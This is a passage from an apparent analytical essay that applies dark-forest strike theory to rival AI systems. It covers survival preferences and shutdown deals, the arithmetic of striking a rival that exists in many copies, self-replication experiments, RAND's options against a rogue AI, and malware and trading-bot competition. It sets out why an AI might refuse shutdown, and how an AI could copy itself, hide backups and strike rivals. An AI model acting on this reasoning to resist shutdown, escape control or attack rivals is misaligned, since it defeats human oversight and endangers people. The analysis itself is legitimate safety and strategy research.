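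Suppose a system that keeps all its computers has a 20% chance of being attacked, and an attack would succeed 80% of the time. Its risk of destruction is 16%. If it gives up half its computers and others believe in its goodwill, the chance of attack falls to 5%. An attack would then succeed 95% of the time because the system is weaker, but its risk of destruction is only about 5%. If the system values its survival at 100, the added safety is worth about 11. A peaceful system should therefore give up the computers if the ordinary work they would have done is worth 5.

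A hostile system would gain the same 11 in safety and lose the same 5 in work, but it would also become worse at fighting. Suppose that winning a war is worth 60 to it, and that giving up the computers reduces its chance of winning from 80% to 40%. It would then lose another 24, for a total loss of 29 against a gain of 11, so it would keep the computers.

Giving up 2% of the computers instead would hardly affect either system's strength. A hostile system would do that to look peaceful, so the others would learn nothing from it. Punishing every refusal harshly can also ruin the signal. If others were certain to attack any system that kept its computers, a hostile system that kept them would face an 80% risk of destruction and could gain about 75 by giving up half. It would therefore send the same signal as everyone else. Giving up computers would still make it less dangerous, which is an advantage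 over a purely symbolic sacrifice.

The peaceful system also takes a risk, since it becomes weaker before it knows whether anyone believes it. If there is still a 20% chance that the others attack, its risk of destruction rises from 16% to 19%. In Ou's simulation, the strong mostly attacked those much weaker than themselves. Rivals could reduce this danger by giving up computers in several steps, with each side waiting for the other before going further. But each step would have to be large enough that a hostile system would refuse to take it.

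Rivals need a third party because they can't tell from a satellite image whether the chips in a building are switched off. The third party would also have to look for replacements elsewhere. This is feasible for a very large system, which would struggle to hide a second site as big as the one it gave up. The check is much less convincing for a small copy, which could hand over one rented server and move to another.

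Evidence of peaceful intentions also goes out of date. A developer can retrain a model or give it new instructions in an afternoon, so inspecting its code or weights would show, at best, what it was like on the day of the inspection. Giving up computers has a more lasting effect, because a system that later turns hostile still has to get them back. Rivals may therefore find it easier to limit their capabilities than to prove their intentions.

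### Whether an AI would put survival first

Ou's version of the survival axiom is extreme because it puts survival ahead of everything else. Ou shows that a single loss from destruction, M, can represent this preference only if the agent's other gains have an upper limit and M is more than twice that limit. An AI system that wanted more of something without limit would fit the axiom only if it refused to trade its survival for any amount of it.

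Dam defends the axiom differently, arguing that if agents have survived, survival is the only thing one can assume they want. This is a reasonable guess about aliens that have lasted for millions of years without anyone's help, but things can survive without wanting to. Wheat has spread over much of the world because people find it useful and plant it. AI models have so far lasted for a similar reason, since developers keep the ones customers want and retire the rest. A system that resisted its own replacement might be less likely to be kept.

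An AI that values its survival only as a means to its goals, as in Bostrom's argument, might accept a settlement that an agent devoted to survival would refuse. Suppose two systems each have a 50% chance of winning a war over the same resources, and the war would destroy 20% of those resources. Each would get an average of 40% of the original resources from war, so both do better with any settlement that gives each more than 40%.

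Suppose others offer to devote 45% of the resources to one system's goal if that system shuts down permanently. A system that cares only about the goal should accept, because 45% is better than 40%, but one that puts survival above everything would fight, because war gives it a 50% chance of surviving and the offer gives it none.

But the same indifference to survival can make a system more dangerous. Suppose a system can keep running with a guaranteed 30% of the resources, or risk destruction in a war from which it expects 40% on average. A system that puts survival first should accept the guaranteed share, while one that cares only about its goal would rather fight for the larger expected share. Threatening to destroy the second system deters it only to the extent that destruction would set back its goal.

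The example assumes that twice as many resources are worth twice as much to a system. For many goals, though, the first resources would provide most of the value. If value rises with the square root of the amount, a 50% chance of getting 80% is worth the same as a guaranteed 20%, so the system should accept the 30% after all. Systems with modest goals are therefore much easier to make peace with than systems that always have a use for more.

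The usual reply is that survival is useful for almost any goal, so an AI would try nearly as hard to protect itself as if it valued survival for its own sake. For example, Dam's model includes agents that value only the damage they do to others, which they can do only while they survive. An AI that agreed to shut down would likewise be unable to do anything more for its goal and would have to rely on others to pursue it.

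How much this matters depends on how far the AI can trust the others. Slantchev (2017) defines a promise as not credible if whoever made it would break it when the time came. A rival would be tempted to break its promise to a system that had already shut down. In the earlier example, the offer of 45% is better than war only if the AI thinks the chance that others will honor it is above 40/45, or about 89%, assuming it gets nothing if they don't. Below that, even an AI that places no value on its own survival would fight rather than shut down. The AI would be much more willing to settle if somebody else could enforce the agreement after the shutdown.

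## Whether a strike can eliminate a rival that exists in copies

In Liu's novel, Luo Ji tests his theory by broadcasting the position of a distant star. An unseen civilization later destroys the star with one small object travelling close to the speed of light, and anyone living there would have died with it. The premise that a strike takes little effort and leaves no survivors depends on the target civilization keeping everything it needs in one place and being unable to move it. Even in the novel, the premise fails for the five warships that escape into deep space, because they would survive the loss of the Sun.

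An AI system can spread out far more easily than a civilization because its weights are a file. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used an openly available model whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Claude and ChatGPT also already run across multiple data centres, according to Vox.

### What counts as destroying an AI

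A copy of an AI system stored on a drive can't do anything by itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a copy as a complete, functional replica only if it includes the weights, the application code and the software environment they run in. To run, the replica also needs chips, electricity and, for now, people to pay the bills and repair the machines.

Air and colleagues also consider the prompt, the instructions given to the model. If an army's system fights only because of these instructions, a copy of its weights without them is not an enemy. But if its hostile goals came from training, every copy has them.

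An attacker could try to eradicate a rival, disable it or take control of its computers. Eradicating it means destroying every copy of the weights, including backups, and preventing the developer from training a similar model again. Disabling it leaves some copies intact but takes away what they need to run.

A disabled rival can't act or reply, so disabling it counts toward strike success (q) for as long as the rival stays disabled. How long that is depends on what the attacker destroys. If the attacker only wipes the machines, the owner can reload them from a backup. In tests by Air and colleagues, an AI agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy a model onto a new server and get it running. If the attacker wrecks the chips or the power supply of a large site, repairs could take many months.

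Disabling a rival gives the attacker a head start. If the attacker's capability doubles every four months, interrupting the rival for a year would put the attacker ahead by a factor of eight, which might be enough to suppress the rival permanently.

Capturing a rival's computers shifts the balance more than destroying them. Suppose two rivals have 100 units of computing power each. If one destroys half of the other's, it leads by 100 to 50, but if it captures that half, it leads by 150 to 50. Captured computers are hard to keep, though, because their owner can unplug them or cancel the stolen credentials, as Hugging Face did.

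### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose a rival has n copies, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it destroys them all is

0.9ⁿ.

If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each copy of a rival, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 35% chance of destroying all ten copies. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.5% chance of destroying each one.

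If a single surviving copy can reply, q is also 0.35. In Changkun Ou's model, the strike threshold is 1 − q when the strike cost is negligible, so it rises from 10% when each side has one copy to 65% when each has ten. Copies also change which choice is safer when a rival can't guess what the other will do. With a base threat of 10%, striking is safer when q is above 0.45. Eight copies on each side lower q to 0.43, which makes restraint safer.

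But one survivor may be too weak to reply. Suppose the ten copies are working sites, and the rival needs a certain number of them to hit back:

| Surviving sites needed to reply | Strike success (q) | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Copies protect a rival's existence better than its ability to retaliate. A rival that needs three of its ten sites to retaliate can be slightly easier to disarm than one that keeps everything at a single site. The sites that could support a serious counterattack are also the hardest to hide.

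A hidden copy might still retaliate later if somebody gave it enough hardware. A developer could leave instructions with people in several countries to restart the system if it stopped responding. This threat would deter an attacker that cares about its future and believes a surviving copy could get the hardware.

### When the copies fail together

The figure of 0.35 assumes that each copy's fate is independent of the others', but copies often depend on the same things. Let c be the probability that the attacker has found some shared flaw that lets it destroy every copy at once. If it hasn't, it destroys each copy independently with probability p. Then

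q = c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

To see the effect of the shared flaw alone, p can vary so that any given copy still has a 90% chance of destruction. For ten copies, when one survivor is enough to reply, the results are:

| Chance of a shared flaw (c) | Chance of destroying each copy otherwise (p) | Strike success (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |

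In the last row, ten copies are no safer than one. Adding more copies doesn't help either, because q can never fall below c.

A shared flaw could be a bug in software that every copy uses, or a password that opens all the machines. If one cloud account pays for all ten copies, whoever controls the account can delete them in minutes. The OpenAI agents' spread through Hugging Face's clusters shows how credentials can link separate machines. Copies of the same model also share its weaknesses, so a message that tricks one into shutting down would probably work on the others.

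Copies that look different can still share a flaw. Air and colleagues found that their agents set up each new copy with different file locations and startup scripts, which makes the copies harder to recognize. But the successful copies all used the same widely available program to run the model, so a serious bug in that program might have exposed them all.

Using different software in each place reduces c, but it may protect less against AI attackers than against older ones. A traditional computer worm carries a fixed set of attacks and can't infect a machine where none of them work. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a self-copying AI agent that spent seven days spreading through a test network of varied machines without knowing their weaknesses in advance. An attacker that can find a new way into each machine doesn't need a flaw that the machines share, because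 it can raise p instead.

Offline storage is a better defence, since no bug in a network can erase a disconnected drive. But every extra copy gives thieves another chance. If each copy has a 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft among ten copies is almost 10%. A thief with the weights could search the model for weaknesses in private, which would raise c for all the remaining copies. The risk of theft therefore gives developers a reason to keep fewer copies, even though more copies would better protect the model against a first strike.

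### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

People can back up an AI system before a strike. A system that could also copy itself would be harder to eliminate, because one copy still running could replace those that were lost.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks skills a system would need to copy itself to other machines, such as passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing power. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access.

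The institute said that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. A system would have to complete several steps in a row unnoticed, whereas the evaluations test simplified versions of the steps. The institute had also seen no model try to replicate unprompted. *RepliBench*, the 2025 paper that introduced the evaluations, had concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly.

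By May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research had tested AI agents on the full sequence of breaking into a server, copying a model onto it and starting the copy. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, one small open model succeeded in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, up from 6% for a version released nine months earlier. Claude had no access to its own weights, so it copied another company's open model.

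In a further test, the small model copied itself onto three more servers, with each new copy attacking the next server. The chain crossed three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help after the first instruction. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At the same pace, a single chain could in principle make about 270 copies in ten days.

An AI system would first have to find 270 suitable servers. Air and colleagues built easy targets with one weakness each and no active defences, and told the agents where to find them. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with powerful enough chips. A frontier system would also have to get its own weights, and it would probably need more hardware than the small model did.

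The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence about real defences, since it involved a working company's systems. But the agents depended on a model that OpenAI was running, so the attack doesn't show that they could have survived if OpenAI had switched it off. As of 2026, a surviving copy's best chance of recovery is probably help from people with spare computers.

Better hacking also helps the side that strikes. The UK AI Security Institute reported that models first completed expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, and estimated that the length of cyber tasks they could complete was doubling at least every eight months. The same skill could help a rival escape to new machines or help its enemy follow it there, so we can't tell from these results alone whether q is rising or falling.

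### What RAND's options could achieve

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined how the United States might act quickly and alone against a dangerous AI that had already spread around the world. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, considered nuclear explosions in space, attacks on the internet and specialized AI tools.

| Option | What it could achieve | Obstacles and costs |
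|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, which send out electromagnetic pulses | Damage to electronics and power grids over wide areas | About 150 explosions for strong pulses over a tenth of the world's land. Buildings shield computers. Nuclear powers might retaliate |
| Withdrawing the routes that internet providers announce to each other | Nearly the whole internet becomes unreachable | Requires control of most of the largest providers, many of them outside the US. A capable AI might find other routes |
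| Shutting down the root servers of the system that translates web names into numerical addresses | Most lookups fail after about a day | Requires control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the US. An AI could use numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Slower traffic, with some regions perhaps cut off | More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, besides satellites and private networks |
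| "Digital vermin", programs that copy themselves and use up computing power | Less computing power for the rogue AI | Speculative. The AI might adapt and remove them |
| Hunter/killer AI that searches for the rogue AI and deletes it | Possibly eradication | May need so much independence that people lose control of it |

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. Shutting down the internet would contain the AI without eradicating it, and would seriously disrupt finance, public safety and other services. The AI tools look more promising than the rest but are highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI might have whole data centres, while its target would have to take over computers that other people were defending.

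This is good evidence that eradicating a widely scattered AI would be hard, even for a powerful government. It is weaker evidence about AI rivals in general, because Vermeer assumes that the target has spread or is about to. He excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, but says they would probably do less collateral damage where the targets are known. A rival with a few large sites is a known target, so a strike could disable it without any of the options in the table.

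Governments could also act before a crisis to make strikes less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prioritize avoiding strategic disaster over winning the race.

### The case for a decisive surprise strike

A system far superior to its rivals might overcome all these difficulties. A. Nobody argues in "The Silent War" that an AGI would be easier to destroy than humanity, because killing everyone would take huge numbers of machines on every continent, while one well-planned attack on an AGI's weak points might be enough. The attacker could find hidden backups by predicting where its rival would keep them. A. Nobody concedes that total destruction would be difficult if the target were fully decentralized or if the attacker lacked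 long-term access to everything its rival could use to restore itself.

Seth Herd makes a related argument in the discussion of his post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* He imagines several groups of people, each with an AGI that follows their orders. An AGI that could improve itself and build factories that build more factories would have little need for allies. Its owners might order it to hide, grow and find a way to destroy every rival AGI before another group gave the same order. A nuclear power that strikes first has to expect devastating retaliation, but Herd thinks these owners could be reasonably confident of surviving and living well.

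The attacker would have to know where its rivals' copies were. If five rivals each had ten independent copies, it would need about a 99.9% chance of finding and destroying each copy to have a 95% chance of destroying all fifty. Greater intelligence would help it search records and guess habits, but would be of little help if an owner had chosen a hiding place at random and left no record. The attacker also couldn't be sure that its list of copies was complete.

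Waiting to learn more would also be risky. If the attacker had a 1% chance of being discovered each week, it would have a 41% chance of being discovered over a year of preparation. Meanwhile, its rivals could make new backups. Herd says the open question is whether anyone could conceal such rapid growth, and suggests that very extensive surveillance might prevent these attempts.

The attacker needs a large lead that nobody has noticed. A lead from more chips and factories would be hard to hide, but one from better algorithms could stay hidden inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Better algorithms are therefore the most plausible route to a decisive strike.

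Even that attacker could hardly count on destroying every copy, but it might not need to. If it disabled every large site at once and then controlled most of the world's chips, the owners of the surviving copies would have few chips to run them on. The attacker could then suppress the rival for a long time, as A. Nobody suggests, while the rival spent most of its intelligence on hiding. But the attacker would have to hold the hardware for years against people who want it back.

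The case for a decisive strike also depends on attackers having a large advantage over defenders. A commenter on Herd's post doubts that the advantage is so large that whoever goes first wins, and suggests that biotechnology comes closest to this. The available replication experiments can't settle the question for computer networks, because their targets had hardly any defences. Defenders could also use strong AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

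A superior system has less reason to strike in the first place, as a small change to Ou's formula shows. Let qₐ be the probability that its strike succeeds and q_b the probability that its rival's would. If r is again the probability that the rival attacks, striking is better than waiting when

r > 1 − qₐ + K/(q_bM).

Suppose qₐ is 0.95 and the strike cost, K, is 1% of the loss from destruction, M. If q_b is also 0.95, the threshold is about 6%. If the rival's strikes would work only 5% of the time, the threshold is 25%, because K is large compared with the danger from such a weak rival.

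The comparison changes if the weak rival is catching up. Suppose the rival's chance of a successful strike will rise from 5% to 95% if the superior system waits. Striking now is then better if the chance of a later attack is above about 1%, assuming a rival that survived would hit back at once, while still weak. If it would wait until it was strong, the threshold is about 6%. A decisive strike is therefore most tempting to a system that has a large lead and expects to lose it.

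## What rivals share, and what a strike would cost the striker

Even a successful strike can hurt the attacker if it destroys something the attacker also needs. The civilization that blows up a distant star in Liu's novel loses nothing, because it lives around a different star. AI rivals on Earth run on chips from the same few factories, and often on the same power grid or in the same rented building. In Changkun Ou's model, such damage is part of the strike cost, K.

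### How large the cost has to be

Striking is never better than waiting once the strike threshold, 1 − q + K/(qM), reaches 1. That happens when

K ≥ q²M.

| Strike success (q) | K/M at which striking never pays |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 |

If strikes work 20% of the time, an attacker should never strike when doing so would cause it a loss at least 4% as bad as its own destruction. If they work 95% of the time, the loss would have to be at least 90% as bad to rule out striking. Smaller losses still discourage strikes. At a 95% success rate, a loss 20% as bad as destruction would raise the threshold for striking from 5% to 26%.

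K also depends on what the attacker values. Suppose a system expects to run for ten years and values each year's computing equally. If a strike also disabled a fifth of its own computers for two years, K would be 0.2 × 2/10, or 4% of M. But a system that puts survival above everything else, as Ou's survival axiom requires, would give up almost any number of computers to be slightly safer. Shared dependence restrains that system only if the strike might destroy it too. If blacking out a power grid carried a 10% risk that the attacker itself would never restart, K would be at least 0.1M.

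### What an attacker could lose

ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest circuit patterns on the most advanced chips. It delivers a few dozen a year, at roughly $200 million or more each. Most of the chips that need them come from TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's processors as well as the ones Google and Amazon design for themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore rely on the same factories even when they use different brands of chip.

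AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix and Micron had sold their entire 2026 output before the year began, so a buyer that lost one supplier could not easily have switched to another.

A system that wrecked these factories would cut off its own supply of new chips along with its rival's. Both systems would keep running, though, because installed chips last for years. The attack would therefore be a very poor first strike, since it would sacrifice the attacker's growth and leave the rival able to hit back.

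Stopping chip production might still appeal to a leader that expects to be overtaken. Suppose one system has 100 units of computing power, growing by half each year, and its rival has 50, doubling each year. After three years the rival would be ahead, by 400 to about 338. If chip production stopped today, the leader would keep its two-to-one advantage for as long as the installed chips lasted. A system whose developer plans to replace it next year would lose even less, because it would never have used most of the chips that went unmade.

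An attack on a power grid takes effect much sooner. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, belongs to a grid that serves about 65 million people. A system that blacked out the region would lose its own machines there once their backup generators ran out of fuel. It would also struggle to limit the damage. In July 2024, a fault on one transmission line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same time, which cut demand on the grid by 1,500 megawatts.

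Rivals may even run on the same cloud provider's computers. Anthropic and OpenAI both rent computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Google also competes with both. A system that disabled a cloud provider's whole region to stop a rival could delete its own copies there, or lose customers it needs. A software fault in Amazon's northern Virginia region in October 2025 disrupted unrelated websites and apps around the world for much of a day.

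All this equipment depends on people. ASML's engineers service its machines inside customers' factories, technicians replace failed servers, and repair crews keep the electricity running. An attack that killed these people or drove them away would eventually stop the attacker's computers too. In A. Nobody's scenario, the victorious AGI turns on humans in the end, but it would first need robots that could do all of this work.

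Rivals in different countries share less. US export controls give Chinese developers a reason to use Huawei's processors, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes. SMIC still uses older ASML machines. If China replaced those machines too, each country could attack the other's chip supply with less harm to its own. Export controls may slow a rival down, but they also weaken one of the reasons not to attack it.

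### Why sharing makes some attacks cheap

Sharing also gives rivals something to fight over, because chips and the electricity to run them are limited.

These limits are less likely to lead to fighting when the supply grows quickly. A system that has 100 units of computing power and can double its total every year by buying more would gain another 50 in about seven months. Seizing 50 from a rival would save it only those seven months, which may not be worth a war. If nobody could buy more chips, a system could grow only by taking them from others.

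An attacker that wants a rival's share of the hardware has to leave the hardware working. It could steal the rival's passwords, delete its programs and rent the machines that become free. This is easier if the two systems run in the same building, but an attack on the building would hurt both.

The formula for unequal strike success shows how much the choice of attack matters. Suppose a return strike by the rival would succeed half the time. The other figures here are also invented:

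| Attack | Chance of disabling the rival | K/M | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting its programs from shared machines | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.70 |
| Blacking out a grid that both use | 0.5 | 0.3 | above 1, so never strike |
| Destroying a site and power plant that only the rival uses | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Deleting a rival's programs takes almost no effort, but the rival can restore them from backups, so deletion is a weak way to prevent an attack. It can still be a profitable way to take computing power. We should therefore expect shared systems to encourage frequent small attacks for gain more than single attacks meant to end a rival. Some malware and trading bots already attack competitors automatically.

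### Malware that removes other malware

Criminals have been deleting each other's programs from hijacked computers for more than twenty years. In early 2004 three email worms, Bagle, Netsky and MyDoom, were spreading among the same poorly protected Windows computers. New versions of Netsky removed the other two from any machine they infected. Datamation quotes messages the worms' writers left for each other in the code. One in Netsky read "We kill malware writers", and a reply in Bagle read "Don't ruin our business."

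According to The Register's *War of the worms turns into war of words* (2004), Bagle's authors released nine versions in less than a week, and MyDoom's authors released one that Netsky could not disable. Kaspersky's *Virus-Writers Declare War On Each Other* (2004) counted five new versions of the three worms within three hours on 3 March. Two weeks later, the security company F-Secure's *Update on the war between Bagle and Netsky worm authors* (Alexey, 2004) reported that Bagle had begun deleting Netsky in return. Somebody new also appeared to have acquired Netsky's code and promised to continue the feud.

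By July, Bagle was replacing Netsky with copies of itself, and Computerworld's *Virus war still creating havoc for corporate users* (2004) reported that the feud had affected more than 70 companies in a week. Neither worm eliminated the other, and both still dominated the November list of threats in Bitdefender's *Netsky and Bagle make the games* (2004), even though in May German police had arrested a teenager who admitted writing Netsky.

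Later malware removed its competitors more systematically. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, took over cameras, routers and other devices to form a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that can flood a target with traffic. Antonakakis, April and colleagues describe how it spread in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. Each infected device scanned the internet for more devices and tried to log in to them with ten username and password pairs from a list of 62 common ones. When a pair worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours.

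Once installed, Mirai killed any competing malware, including other versions of itself. Sinanovic and Mrdovic (2017) found that it also occupied the network ports those programs had used, so they couldn't restart, and kept searching the device's memory for similar malware. After Mirai's author published the code, competing operators produced dozens of variants.

Hackers who run cryptocurrency miners on hijacked machines have an even stronger reason to remove rival software, because a miner uses as much of the processor as it can get. Two equal miners on one machine each earn half as much as one would alone. In 2019, malware from a group called Pacha searched hijacked cloud servers for the miner of a rival group, Rocke, and shut it down. AI systems that share a processor would compete for its time in the same way.

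On a single hijacked device, the premise that strikes are easy and effective largely holds. The newcomer can usually delete its rival while losing almost nothing, and the device keeps working for the winner, so the strike threshold is close to zero. Intentions are often easy to read, since a program that carries a list of competitors to delete is plainly hostile to them.

The same strike would not destroy a whole botnet. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) put Aisuru, then the world's largest botnet, at about 300,000 devices. Losing one of them hardly matters to its operators, who may infect it again later. A botnet can still lose most of its devices gradually, and Aisuru outcompeted nearly all rival botnets within about a year. It also benefited when US authorities dismantled a competitor called Rapper Bot in August 2025 and the remaining botnets divided up its devices. Roland Dobbins of the security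 company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that even after such a device was rebooted and cleaned, something else would generally infect it within minutes.

Much of the damage fell on people outside the competition. Aisuru's traffic was so heavy that it slowed the internet for neighbours whose devices were uninfected. Even large harm to bystanders does not raise K.

A shared resource gives no protection against an attacker that doesn't need it. The operators had good reason to keep the hijacked devices working, but BrickerBot's author had no use for them. That malware, which appeared in 2017, was designed to wreck insecure devices to keep them out of botnets, and its author claimed to have disabled more than ten million.

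Some botnets appear to avoid competition. In *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023), Böck, Sundermann and colleagues tracked Hajime and Mozi, two botnets descended from Mirai, for over eight months and found that only 0.8% of their infected internet addresses overlapped. Hajime had ten ways to break into devices and Mozi had fifteen. They shared only four, although the rest had been public for years. Böck and colleagues speculate that the operators chose different methods to get devices to themselves. The low overlap alone is weak evidence of this, since each botnet may have kept the other out, but the different methods make avoidance more plausible.

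Keeping rivals out by changing a device's firewall also seems to be rare. *An Automated and Comprehensive Framework for IoT Botnet Detection and Analysis (IoT-BDA)* (2021) found that only eight of 4,077 malware samples did so, though others may have excluded rivals by different means.

Fighting has intensified where many operators want the same devices. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast (2026) examined Jackskid, a botnet that infects Android TV devices among others. Its installation scripts remove six rival programs by name. The program also looks for unfamiliar competitors in three ways and kills new ones within milliseconds of their starting. Davila, Navarrete and Santos report in *The invisible warzone*, the abstract of a talk scheduled for October 2026, that several botnets on smart TVs and set-top boxes now carry instructions for removing one another. They also found a new botnet framework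 whose code contained reasoning left behind by a language model, so AI is already helping to write this kind of malware.

Apparent rivals may not be rivals. Nokia Deepfield (2026) concludes in its slides that Jackskid, Aisuru and a third botnet, Kimwolf, belong to one operation. In 2004, The Register quoted a security executive who suspected the worm feud might be staged. If either is right, some of these episodes are poor evidence of how real competitors behave.

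Patching does more to reduce this fighting than any victory, because a device is of little use to a botnet once the security hole it relied on is closed. In 2004, Bitdefender's technology chief assumed that patches had caused other kinds of malware to drop off its list, though he admitted that the cause was unclear. The feud itself may have sped up the defences, since according to iTnews' *Bagle, Netsky and MyDoom feud at your expense*, the almost daily releases forced administrators to update their antivirus systems faster. Better security on shared computers would similarly leave AI rivals with less to gain by attacking each other.

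### Trading bots on Ethereum

Ethereum is a public ledger for digital money and programs, called smart contracts, that anyone can use. In 2020, a new transaction normally waited in a public pool until one of the ledger's operators, called miners, included it in the next block of transactions. Miners usually put the transactions with the highest fees first. A bot could therefore find a profitable transaction in the pool, copy it with its own address as the recipient, and pay a higher fee to go first.

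Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020), in *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, describe losing a race of this kind. Somebody had accidentally sent tokens worth about $12,000 to a smart contract belonging to Uniswap, a currency exchange. Anyone could have taken them by calling one of the contract's functions, but for about eight hours nobody did. Robinson wanted to return them to the owner. He expected an ordinary rescue transaction to reveal the money to every bot watching the pool of pending transactions.

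He and several engineers tried to disguise the rescue by splitting it between two contracts of their own. One would activate the other, which would then collect the tokens, and both steps had to go into the same block. The second step would fail if a bot tested it alone. But the service they used to submit transactions kept rejecting the second step, and after several attempts they let it go into a later block. Someone else took the money within seconds of the second step reaching the pool.

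This example shows the value of silence, because the money was safe while nobody drew attention to it, even though anyone could have found it. Taking it cost little and could not be undone, and the ledger had no way to punish the bot. The bot also needed a delay, but only the short wait between when a transaction is submitted and when it enters a block.

The bot's attack is a much weaker example of preemption. The bot had no reason to fear the rescuers and attacked only for profit. Its victims lost money but could try again elsewhere, a far smaller loss than extinction. The attack didn't depend on unreadable intentions or the chain of suspicion. The case doesn't show that rivals attack each other out of fear, though "dark forest" is a fair name for a place where acting openly attracts thieves.

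The bots also competed with one another. If two of them found the same $12,000, each would gain by outbidding the other until the fee was close to $12,000, and the miner would get nearly all of the money. Competition over a shared system may therefore mostly enrich whoever runs it.

Even so, bots and miners had a strong reason not to damage Ethereum, since their profits came from it. Robinson and Konstantopoulos worried that this might not be enough. They expected miners to start taking such opportunities themselves, and perhaps to rewrite recent blocks to steal one another's gains, which would make the ledger unstable. Each miner could profit from a rewrite while everyone shared the damage, so shared dependence may not stop attacks that each do only a little harm.

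Users soon found ways to avoid the public pool. The post on the website of Paradigm, the investment firm where Robinson and Konstantopoulos worked, had already suggested giving a transaction directly to a miner. In early 2021 a research group called Flashbots opened a private auction in which bots sent miners sealed bids. Competitors could no longer copy bidders' transactions from the pool, and losing bidders paid nothing. Ordinary users later got private channels too.

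These channels made open bidding wars less attractive, but users had to trust their operators. CoinDesk's *Ethereum, Dark Forests and the Limits of Transparency* (2020) had already argued that transparency does not solve untrustworthiness. In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in the private system to see bots' transactions early and took about $25 million from the bots. US prosecutors later charged two brothers over the attack. A few specialised firms also now assemble most of the blocks, so users depend heavily on them.

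trent (2020), a writer who answered the original post, agreed that Ethereum's openness has costs but described the system as "a global arena for cooperative games". Both descriptions can be true. Strangers were trading and lending through the same ledger while bots raided the public pool, and the private auctions reduced the raids without closing the ledger to anyone. AI rivals could adopt similar rules for shared computers, such as sealed bids for scarce processor time. Such rules would reduce fights over resources, but they would do little about a rival that wanted to destroy the others.

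### If one rival becomes self-sufficient

Shared supplies would protect rivals less if one system got its own. Power would be the easiest to secure, since a site can run on its own gas turbines, as Colossus 2 did at first. Chip factories take much longer. Even with decades of experience and machines from existing suppliers, TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. A fully independent system would also have to make the lithography machines, memory and chemicals, and replace the people who maintain the machines. A very capable AI might do all this faster, but it would still need those suppliers and workers until it had replaced them.

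Independence would lower K gradually. Suppose that at first a strike would cost the attacker 0.3M in shared supplies, and that this falls as it builds its own:

| K/M | Threshold if q = 0.5 | Threshold if q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | above 1, so never strike | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

If strikes are unreliable, even an independent system should strike only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to attack. If strikes nearly always work, independence removes most of its reason to wait. A rival that foresaw this might be tempted to attack while the system's factories were still being built, although it would put its own supplies at risk if both still relied on the same companies.

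Independence also makes a system easier to attack selectively. While two rivals share a grid and a cloud provider, neither can destroy these without hurting itself. Once a system moves to its own power station and factories, rivals can attack those with little harm to themselves. A system may therefore be safer if it stays partly dependent, at least until its defences can make up for the lost protection.

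## Who can see a strike and answer it

The last premise of the dark-forest argument is that nobody can work out who struck and punish them. The basic strike threshold therefore includes only the two sides, so a striker has to fear only a target that survives. An AI system that attacked a rival on Earth would be surrounded by governments, companies and other AI systems, some of which it might not know about.

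### When the list of onlookers is incomplete

Dam calls a situation an open roster when no agent can know that its list of the other agents is complete. The paper works out how far this undermines a decision that rests only on facts about the agent already found. In its model, time passes in steps, and an agent that has located another can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Each agent wants to survive for as many steps as possible.

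Suppose an agent faces a known aggressor that will attack in every step after the first. Each attack has a 99% chance of killing the agent. The agent's own strike has a 90% chance of destroying the aggressor, and the agent has a 90% chance of surviving any step in which it isn't attacked. Over three steps, the agent is certain to be present at the start of the first and has a 90% chance of reaching the second. Its chance of reaching the third is under 1% if it does nothing and about 73% if it strikes. The sum of these chances is the expected number of steps the agent reaches, which is 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a difference of 0.722.

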